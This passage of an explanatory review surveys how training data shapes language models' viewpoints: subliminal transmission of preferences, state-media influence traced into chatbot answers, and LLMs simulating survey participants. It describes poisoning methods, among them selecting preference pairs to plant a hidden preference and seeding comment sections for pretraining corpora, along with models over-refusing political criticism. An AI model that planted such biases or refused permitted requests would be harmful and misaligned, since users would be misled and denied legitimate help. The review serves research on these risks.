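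The later paper by Feng, Springer and colleagues overturns that conclusion. They adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, and the smallest add-ons then transmitted the preference best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones. The researchers suggest that limits on training favour simple changes, and that preferring cats is a simpler way to imitate the teacher than memorising its numbers.

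Nief and colleagues also object that the effect can depend on the student's background instructions. In one test, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when its background instructions matched those used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them, close to its original 8.9%. Feng, Springer and colleagues kept the instructions the same throughout, so their results don't answer this objection.

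### Why removing partisan documents may not be enough

Related experiments use more ordinary text than number lists. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer everyday requests. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject, and any that a judge model flagged as suspicious after being told what to look for. Student models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and models could often recognise, so better filtering might have helped.

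*Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a student model on teacher models' correct answers to science questions can shift the student's behaviour. One teacher accepted harmful requests and another avoided them. The researchers kept only questions that every teacher could answer correctly, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

A preference can also spread through the choice of documents, with no change to their contents. Aden-Ali and colleagues started with existing pairs of better and worse answers and scored each pair by

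$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

where $p$ is the question, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the better and worse answers, $\pi$ is the model's probability and $s$ is an instruction such as "You really love owls." Suppose a model normally finds the better answer twice as likely as the worse one, and three times as likely with the owl instruction. Then $w$ is $\log 3 - \log 2$, or about 0.41. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the preference, even though each pair may look unremarkable. This is a deliberate trick, but quality filters also use a model's scores to decide which text to keep.

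A developer who deleted every openly partisan page could therefore still pass on a viewpoint through text from an older model, the choice of what to keep, or example answers like Alpaca's. The risk is greatest when a new model is trained on text from a closely related one. OpenAI has used earlier models to generate training data, but outsiders don't know whether those models shared a base with their successors. Most of the experiments involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or religion, and a whole political outlook may be harder to transmit.

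Deleting partisan pages might still weaken a slant, since training on left-wing and right-wing Reddit text shifted RoBERTa's political leaning in opposite directions. None of these experiments tested this directly, which would require pretraining the same model twice, once with those pages and once without, and then giving both versions identical post-training.

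## State media traced from newspaper to chatbot answer

Training experiments show that text can change a model's views, but they don't show whether a commercial chatbot learned a particular view from a particular publisher. The fullest attempt to trace a viewpoint from its source to a chatbot's answers is *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026. In it, Waight, Yang and colleagues combine six studies to argue that governments already influence chatbots through the media they control. Five of the studies concern China, where earlier research had identified newspaper articles that the government wrote.

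No single study traces state media all the way from newspaper to chatbot answer, because companies keep their training data private. The researchers concede that each result has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that state influence best explains all six together.

### Government scripts in a web corpus

China's central government sometimes sends newspapers a script, which they print as news. Some of the same researchers had already traced 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers to such scripts. For the first study, they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets of articles "state-coordinated media".

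They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl that has about 189 million documents in Chinese. A program compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 86% of them involved copying, and the other thought 95% did.

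The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents containing particular political terms, but stayed close to the overall rate among pages about football and the weather. The matches are therefore unlikely to be just common Chinese phrases.

Most of the matched documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article rather than reprinting it in full, and many are web pages that mix unrelated content. Only 12% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery maker and a site for reading novels. A developer who excluded every known Chinese government and news site would therefore keep most of the documents that contain the state's wording.

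Waight and colleagues note that the 1.64% represents about 41 times as many documents as come from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This ratio overstates the difference because it counts state wording wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on its own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

### State phrases that chatbots can complete

CulturaX can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic used, so the second study looked for traces of state text in their models. Models memorise a small part of their training text, especially passages that recur. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's ending with the real one.

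An ending counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of its characters had to be changed to match the real one. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as large a share as for the ordinary phrases. With a limit of 20%, about half as many state phrases counted as memorised. One memorised phrase was a formula about following Xi Jinping Thought and strengthening the "Four Consciousnesses". Several of the memorised ordinary phrases were website disclaimers that reposting an article doesn't imply agreement with it.

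These percentages don't measure how much state media the models trained on, because the researchers chose the phrases that models were most likely to have memorised.

A model might also complete a slogan it had never seen if the ending were easy to guess. To test this, the researchers calculated the entropy of each opening, a measure of how unpredictable its ending is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p(x_i)\log p(x_i)$$

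Here $p(x_i)$ is the share of cases in which opening $X$ continues with ending $x_i$. If an opening always has the same ending, its entropy is zero. Entropy was zero for 44% of the ordinary openings but only 6.5% of the state ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

Waight and colleagues think that models memorised the state phrases because they are repeated so often. This fits poorly with their counts from a sample of CulturaX, where a typical ordinary opening appeared 3,469 times and a typical state opening 89 times. Commercial corpora may contain more state text than CulturaX, or something else may make the state phrases easy to memorise.

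The test also can't identify the source from which a model learned a phrase. A model could learn the slogan from an article criticising the Four Consciousnesses, and it can reproduce a slogan without favouring the opinion behind it in its answers.

### Training Llama on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's opinions. The researchers chose Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

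- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English examples, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

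After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and general web text had the smallest. The paper and its supplement print some answers from the versions that had trained on 64,000 documents, shortened here:

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
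|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| Other state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers to the first question fit the overall pattern. On the second question, general web text produced a false answer that was more positive than the one from state-controlled news, so single examples don't reliably reflect the averages.

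These results may partly reflect Chinese text being more favourable to China whoever writes it, since even general web text made the model more favourable to China. But that can't explain why scripted articles had a larger effect than other Chinese news on similar topics. Censors also remove criticism from the Chinese internet, so the gap between scripted news and web text may understate the state's contribution, and nobody has an uncensored version of the mainland Chinese web for comparison.

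The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a real chatbot. One of Nature's referees objected that companies mix state text with neutral and critical writing, whereas the researchers trained this model almost entirely on state text. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large part of the CulturaX material on sensitive subjects, and that they had also tested two other kinds of text. They agreed that the experiment is only suggestive.

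Another result supports the referee's caution. The effect of the scripted news weakened when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so a commercial chatbot that gets much of its post-training in Chinese might show a weaker effect. The main findings still held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese and less so in Korean. These writing systems share characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, so the model represents them with some of the same tokens. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. In the earlier experiment with party manifestos, opinions learned in English spread almost equally to four other Western languages. Those models were already fairly proficient in all five languages,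 which may explain the difference.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state text mostly affects answers in its own language, commercial chatbots should give more favorable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the more positive answer in each pair without knowing which one came from the Chinese prompt.

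On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on average. On 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, no better than chance. So GPT-3.5 is not simply more positive about everything when it answers in Chinese.

The results behind the 52.8% varied by question, though. On some questions most assistants preferred the Chinese answer, and on others most preferred the English one. The questions covered Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un as well as Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In a larger audit with AI judges, the Chinese answers were more favourable to Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country, while comparisons about the United States and Britain were close to even. This fits the researchers' theory, since Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments,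 but it would also fit a general tolerance of authoritarian leaders in Chinese writing.

In the same audit, larger models had a bigger gap between languages on questions about China. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Correcting the AI judges' ratings with human ones made little difference.

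The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 Chinese prompts from the WildChat conversations and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese, so the result doesn't depend on how academics phrase their questions. However, WildChat's users may not be typical, because they had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access.

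In a separate sample of WildChat conversations, 46 of 98 prompts about Chinese politics were requests for ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and only 29 were questions. State media wording could therefore end up in an essay that a student submits under their own name.

This evidence doesn't show that the English answers are neutral. English-language writing about China may be unusually harsh, and comparing two languages can't show which answer is closer to the truth. The 75.3% figure also doesn't rule out ordinary patriotism as an explanation. If people everywhere write warmly about their own country, a model would describe China more favorably in Chinese even if China had a free press.

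### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study is the best evidence against the patriotism explanation. If patriotism were the cause, a model should also describe Denmark more favorably in Danish than in English, whereas government control should produce the effect mainly where the press isn't free.

The researchers chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live, so that each country's own media would be a major source of text about it. They asked two GPT models and two Claude models about each country's political system, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

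In countries with a less free press, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. Patriotism alone would not explain this, because in the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between languages and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the national language.

Waight and colleagues also asked the models about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country. The link with press freedom largely disappeared, so the models weren't just more positive about politics in general in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Five other measures of media freedom led to the same conclusion. The differences were much smaller for questions about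 leaders, probably because the models, especially Claude, avoid judging individual politicians.

The result is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. Small languages appear at both ends of the index, including Estonian and Turkmen, which makes it less likely that the result comes from how much text each language has online. A harder problem is that state control can affect a model without state media, because governments also frighten people into silence. If citizens don't dare to criticise the president online, a model will learn a kinder picture of the president even if its training data includes no state newspapers.

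The requirement about speakers also excluded some obvious cases, such as Russia and Iran. Only six of the 37 countries included have the index's worst rating.

Official text can influence answers without being propaganda. In a supplementary test, the researchers asked three models when children should have particular vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries. The models gave the American schedule 65% to 78% of the time. Even where a country's own timing was different, they gave the American one in at least half of cases. For those doses, GPT-4o was more likely to give the country's own timing when a larger share of its language's speakers lived there, with an estimated chance of about 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers and 17% for one with 98%.

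### Newer models

The models in the Nature paper are old, and the researchers collected some of the answers in 2023. On their website, they repeat parts of the work with nine more recent models. *Model Audit* reports that all nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same link with press freedom across the 37 countries.

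These results aren't directly comparable with the originals. The website uses a panel of AI judges for most models and drops any question that a model refused in either language. In the China audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. If models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, the comparison leaves out the most important ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, also reveals a weakness in comparing languages. Its Chinese answers about China were the more favourable ones in only 59% of comparisons, which makes it look more even-handed than Claude Opus or GPT-4o did in the paper. But the gap is small because its English answers are strongly pro-China too. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with each other in the same language, as well as each model with itself across languages. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking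 players from the results of their matches. Each player $i$ has a strength $s_i$, and its chance of beating player $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China is about 40 times the average, so it would give the more favourable answer in 40 of 41 comparisons with an average opponent, or about 98%. Waight and colleagues warn that American companies could hide state influence in a similar way. If a chatbot secretly translated every question into English, it would show no gap between languages, but any state influence on its English answers would remain.

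Refusals can also favour a government. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. In requests sent from Australia, the board asked ten models to write political criticism. They refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi, once on the grounds that such criticism could be illegal in China. State media may not be the cause, since a model could learn about these laws from any accurate source and then apply them too widely. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so companies can avoid such refusals.

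### A message without its source

Waight and colleagues worry most that state influence through training data "severs information and opinion from their source", so that state rhetoric reads as impartial text. Someone who opens a party newspaper can see who published it and discount what it says. Readers lose that information when a commercial newspaper prints a government script as ordinary news and other websites copy parts of it. The publisher then affects pretraining only if the text names it. When a chatbot describes China as a "people's democracy", neither the user nor the company may be able to tell where the phrase came from.

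The six studies make it likely that models pick up state wording and repeat it without attribution. They didn't test whether readers find the message more convincing when a chatbot repeats it this way. The researchers raise this only as a fear, but it is plausible because some regular users consider chatbots neutral. An experiment could test it by showing people the same paragraph, attributed to a chatbot for some and to a state newspaper for others.

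In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) is less cautious and tells readers to expect their chatbot to "parrot propaganda", which goes further than the evidence. The researchers acknowledge they can't know what a commercial model would say if it had never seen state media. Their list of state-coordinated articles also misses most of the indirect ways China's government influences writing, so the true share of affected text could be well above 1.64%.

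"Launder" also suggests intent, and nobody has shown that any government set out to influence these American models. The researchers say in their summary, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that governments may affect training data inadvertently when they try to control what their citizens read. They warn in the Nature paper that governments could start influencing it on purpose. State outlets are well placed for this because they often publish without a paywall, while many reputable news sites ask AI crawlers to stay away.

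A government, or anyone else, could also plant text on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public comment sections are a feasible route into training corpora. Some propagandists may already be targeting AI models. Hendrix quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, who says that propaganda outlets posing as legitimate media often exist mainly to feed false claims to these models. The methods in the six studies couldn't distinguish such a campaign from ordinary propaganda, because a sentence has the same effect on a model whatever its author intended.

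## When models stand in for human participants

Messeri and Crockett's Surrogate, a model that answers in place of research subjects, depends on the belief that a chatbot can represent everyone's views. Researchers can test this belief by having a model answer as particular people and then asking those people the same questions.

### Making a simulated participant

To simulate a participant, a researcher writes a persona prompt describing somebody (say, a divorced 45-year-old woman in Ohio who votes Republican), adds a survey question with its answer options, and has the model answer. Repeating this for thousands of personas, or many times for one, produces data that looks like survey data. A digital twin is a simulated participant based on one real person, whose interview or earlier answers go into the prompt.

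*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists several advantages of using models in place of human participants: they are fast and cheap, don't get tired, can answer the same survey repeatedly, and can face distressing scenarios without being harmed. One start-up that sells simulated people has raised $100 million from investors.

### Borrowing the right mix of people

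People who write on the web aren't a fair sample of any country. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed a way around this, which they called silicon sampling. The researcher takes people's backgrounds from a representative survey and uses the model only to predict how someone with each background would answer. For a vote $V$ and a background $B$,

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

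where the survey supplies $P(B)$ and the model supplies $P(V \mid B)$.

Suppose young people wrote 80% of the text about a policy and 60% of them favour it, while old people wrote the other 20% and 30% of them favour it. A model that reproduced its corpus would report 54% support. If the country is half young and half old, prompting the model with equal numbers of young and old personas gives the correct figure, 45%. But this only works if the model has learned old people's level of support correctly from the small amount of text they wrote.

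Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and had it predict their votes. The predictions correlated with the reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94 in three presidential elections, including the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended.

But the backgrounds included party and ideology, which usually predict a person's vote. GPT-3's prediction matched the respondent's vote 97% of the time for strong partisans. For independents in 2020, it matched 53% of the time, with a correlation of 0.02, which is about as good as chance. Independents are hard for anyone to predict, as Argyle and colleagues point out, but that is also why pollsters most need to ask them.

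In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave the model much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and the whole transcript went into the prompt. On a standard social survey, the simulated people chose the same answer as the real ones 69% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own. Simulations based only on age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on this measure, so using interviews instead closed about half of the gap to 100%. The interviews also made accuracy more equal across racial and ideological groups.

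Park and colleagues also put the simulated people through five published experiments. The simulated people showed the same four effects as the human participants and, like them, did not show the fifth. The simulated and human effect sizes correlated at 0.98, but one experiment with an enormous effect largely determines that figure. Without it, the correlation is about 0.75. In three of the other experiments, the simulated effect was three to nine times too large.

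### A harder test for digital twins

Digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on, as Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. Peng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on topics ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They gave the same studies to each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

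They scored accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. For each of 164 outcomes, they also calculated whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
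|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over the demographic facts, and the difference could easily be chance. They did help the model rank people, but the correlation was only 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero.

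These results look much worse than Park's, partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Nearly everybody likes clean water and dislikes fraud. A twin that reproduced only these common views would match almost anyone on both questions, but its answers wouldn't show which of two people dislikes fraud more, which is usually what a social scientist wants to know.

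A correlation of 0.20 is also less weak than it sounds, because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers plus up to 650 people's actual responses to the new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed responses from about 180 people to match the twins, which used none.

### Wrong averages

The twins' errors also matter to survey researchers who only need the average to be right. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people. Creating more twins wouldn't reduce this error, because they all share it.

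Some of this error comes from whose text and whose ratings shaped the model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with those of 60 American groups. All nine models are now obsolete. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, which roughly matches the rater demographics OpenAI had published. Every model represented people over 65 poorly, and almost none of OpenAI's raters were that old. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group improved its match with most groups by a similar amount, so the gaps between groups remained.

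The pattern persists in newer models. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also more trusting than the people they simulated, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and far better informed. Some of this probably comes from post-training, which rewards models for being correct and agreeable. A good simulation of the public has to be wrong about as often as the public is, and about as prejudiced. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which argues in favour of simulation, recommends reducing the biases that make a simulation less accurate rather than all social biases.

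An accurate overall average can also hide errors that cancel out. In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT answer as each of 7,530 ANES respondents, rating its feelings towards various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The overall averages were fairly close to the real ones. But simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and such errors often reached 10 to 20 points. The simulated answers therefore make American society look more hostile than it is.

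Recent tests found similar problems. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for Pew that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared simulated answers with those of 2,000 American adults and found that the simulated answers failed on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Pew's findings are consistent with it.

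### Too little variation

Suppose 60% of a group agrees with a statement. If a model always gives the majority answer, 100% of the simulated participants will agree, whether the researcher simulates 50 people or 50,000.

Simulating more people makes a wrong result look more precise. The usual margin of error for a share $p$ from $n$ answers is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If 60% of real people agree with a statement but the model agrees 90% of the time, 1,000 simulated people give a result of 90%, plus or minus 1.9 points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points, but the result is still 30 points too high. The margin covers only random sampling error, not the error from sampling the wrong population.

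Real models come close to this. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any group of actual Democrats would give him. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Smith reports that some answers are still nearly universal in simulated samples.

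Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, attribute the collapse to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. This doesn't seem quite right, because in the earlier example of a corpus with a 75/25 split, the training penalty was smallest when the model reproduced the split. Pretraining by itself therefore shouldn't erase a minority view. Post-training and low temperatures are more plausible causes. Santurkar and colleagues found the collapse in a post-trained model, and Karouzos and colleagues measured how much post-training narrowed Olmo 3's answers. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether pretraining is responsible, because all four of their models had been fine-tuned as assistants.

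Their measurements are still useful. In 100 replies to each question, GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced gibberish, and the replies still didn't cover the range of human opinion.

The narrow range of simulated answers can lead researchers to plan studies with too few participants. The political scientists who tested ChatGPT used its answers to calculate how many people they would need to detect a rise in partisan hostility, and got 33. The same calculation with the variation and effect size from the human survey gives about 300.

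### Groups as outsiders describe them

A simulation can match the average and spread of people's answers and still misrepresent what they would say. Wang and colleagues asked Americans from 16 groups open-ended questions about their lives and opinions, and asked other people to answer as if they belonged to those groups. They then checked which set of answers the models' replies resembled more.

When GPT-4 was prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its reply mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine a blind person saying this, but blind people have opinions about immigration for the same reasons as everyone else. When the question was what life is like for the group, the replies for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers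 in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures on each of four models). The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. The models did not show this tendency in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on raters. Writers rarely state their race or disability, so a web page containing the words "a blind person" is often about blind people rather than by one. White people seldom mention being white, which may be why the replies written in their voice did so badly on this test. If this explanation is right, a prompt that gives a name typical of a group should work better than one that states the group, since names appear beside people's own writing. Names generally did work better for Black men and women, though the replies still didn't fully match what those people wrote about themselves.

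These were models from 2023, but newer models still rely on demographic labels. Peng and colleagues gave each digital twin 500 of a person's answers, yet the twins' responses were closer to those of a model that knew only the person's demographics than to the person's own.

### Results that depend on the wording or the version

The ChatGPT experiment on feelings towards groups also showed how easily such results can change. The researchers ran one prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. In July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were somewhat cooler. A scientist who had published the April results could not have reproduced them, and OpenAI had not made its changes to the model public.

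Wording also matters. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios that models and people had rated similarly in earlier research. The ratings became significantly less similar, though the size of the change varied by model. They suggest this is because a model handles text resembling its training data well but may respond to unfamiliar text differently from a person.

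People tend to stick with whatever option a form has already selected, and a classic study of this effect appears in many textbooks. Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong effect when given that study but none when given a newly designed one. The twins had probably learned the published result rather than the habit behind it. Success at repeating famous experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate new ones.

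Using a fixed version of an open model prevents silent updates from affecting the results. The results can still depend on how the prompt is worded, so a careful researcher would also run several versions of the prompt and report the results from each.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Researchers can keep the simulation and use a smaller number of real people to correct it. The simplest version takes the model's average prediction for everyone and adds its average error for the people who were actually asked:

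$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction for a person, $y$ is the person's real answer, $N$ is the number of people simulated and $n$ is the number asked. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and predicts that 70% support a policy. The researcher then asks a random 100 of them, and 57% say yes. The model had predicted 69% for those 100 people, which is 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting 12 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

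The correction works only if the 100 people are a random sample of the population that the model is simulating, and most of them reply. If only graduates reply, and the model is off by 0.05 for graduates, the corrected estimate will be 0.65 and still badly wrong. The 100 people must also be asked the same question as the model, with the same wording. The model must not have learned from their answers, or its errors for them will be smaller than its errors for everyone else. A new prompt or model version needs a new correction. To report results for a subgroup, the researcher also needs enough real people from that subgroup.

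*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tested this kind of correction on two large surveys. As few as 100 human answers brought the bias below 5%. With a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for correction worked better than using all of them to fine-tune the model.

The 100 interviews alone would also have given an unbiased estimate, 0.57 in the example, so adding the simulation helps only if it makes the estimate more precise. With a very large simulated sample and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. At the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, that is 4%, so 100 interviews plus unlimited twins are as precise as about 104 interviews alone. At a correlation of 0.7, they would be as precise as nearly 200. Without the weighting, poor predictions can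 make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such methods help in experiments and provide software for dividing a budget between people and predictions.

### Where simulation is useful

The best-supported use is forecasting which of several messages or treatments will have the largest average effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as good as human forecasts. The version published in Nature in 2026 confirms that the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.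 However, the predicted effects were larger than the real ones, and the correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies.

A model can forecast the results of experiments even though it predicts individuals and averages poorly, because an experiment measures the difference between two groups. An error that affects both groups equally cancels out. If a model overstates support for a policy by ten points both for people who read a new argument and for people who don't, it can still be right about how much the argument raises support.

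That cancellation no longer works when researchers ask which people respond to which treatments. According to *The AI interviewer*, a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Performance also depends on a study's topic and location. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of published field experiments with about 78% accuracy, but did worse on studies about gender and studies conducted outside the West.

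Piloting is another sensible use. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for one of their studies, and suggest using simulations to compare question wordings and choose what to measure before paying real participants. Wang and colleagues, who are much more critical, also accept pilot studies, because real people still take part afterwards. A bad pilot wastes some time, which is less harmful than publishing a false claim about a group of people because simulated answers replaced a survey. However, simulated answers vary too little to be used for planning sample sizes.

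Models are poorly suited to simulating small or poorly documented groups because they have little text by members of these groups to learn from, and often more text about them by outsiders. Correcting the simulated answers is also difficult because it requires a random sample of the same people, who are hard to reach. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet. A model prompted to answer as one of these people will still answer fluently, which can hide how little text by them it has learned from.

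New events raise a similar problem, because training data can't include the public's reaction to a scandal that breaks after the data is collected. A researcher can put the news in the prompt, but the model then has to predict the reaction from older scandals, and a poll is most valuable when people react differently than they did before.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasting something countable from measuring what people think. An election forecaster can use any model that works, without interviewing voters, because the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. Most opinions have no such count. If a company uses simulated people to report that 62% of nurses are satisfied with their jobs, the only way to check the figure is to ask nurses.

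## When models read, propose, code and review research

Models can stand in for a study's participants, but they can also take over researchers' work, including reading the literature, suggesting what to study, sorting the data and judging the results. These tasks fall under the roles Messeri and Crockett call Oracle, Quant and Arbiter. A model's viewpoint can affect all of them, even when no one asks for its opinion.

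### Summarising the literature

A model can bias a research summary through which papers it finds, which findings it mentions and which side it describes as mainstream. Someone who reads only the summary can't see what it left out.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of claims that models make. They tested general topics such as democracy and nuclear weapons, along with people and events from 12 countries, rather than scientific papers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics and collected 1.7 million answers. A language model then broke the answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning.

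A simple count of the groups would treat a claim that appears once like a claim that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used the exponential of Shannon entropy, a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

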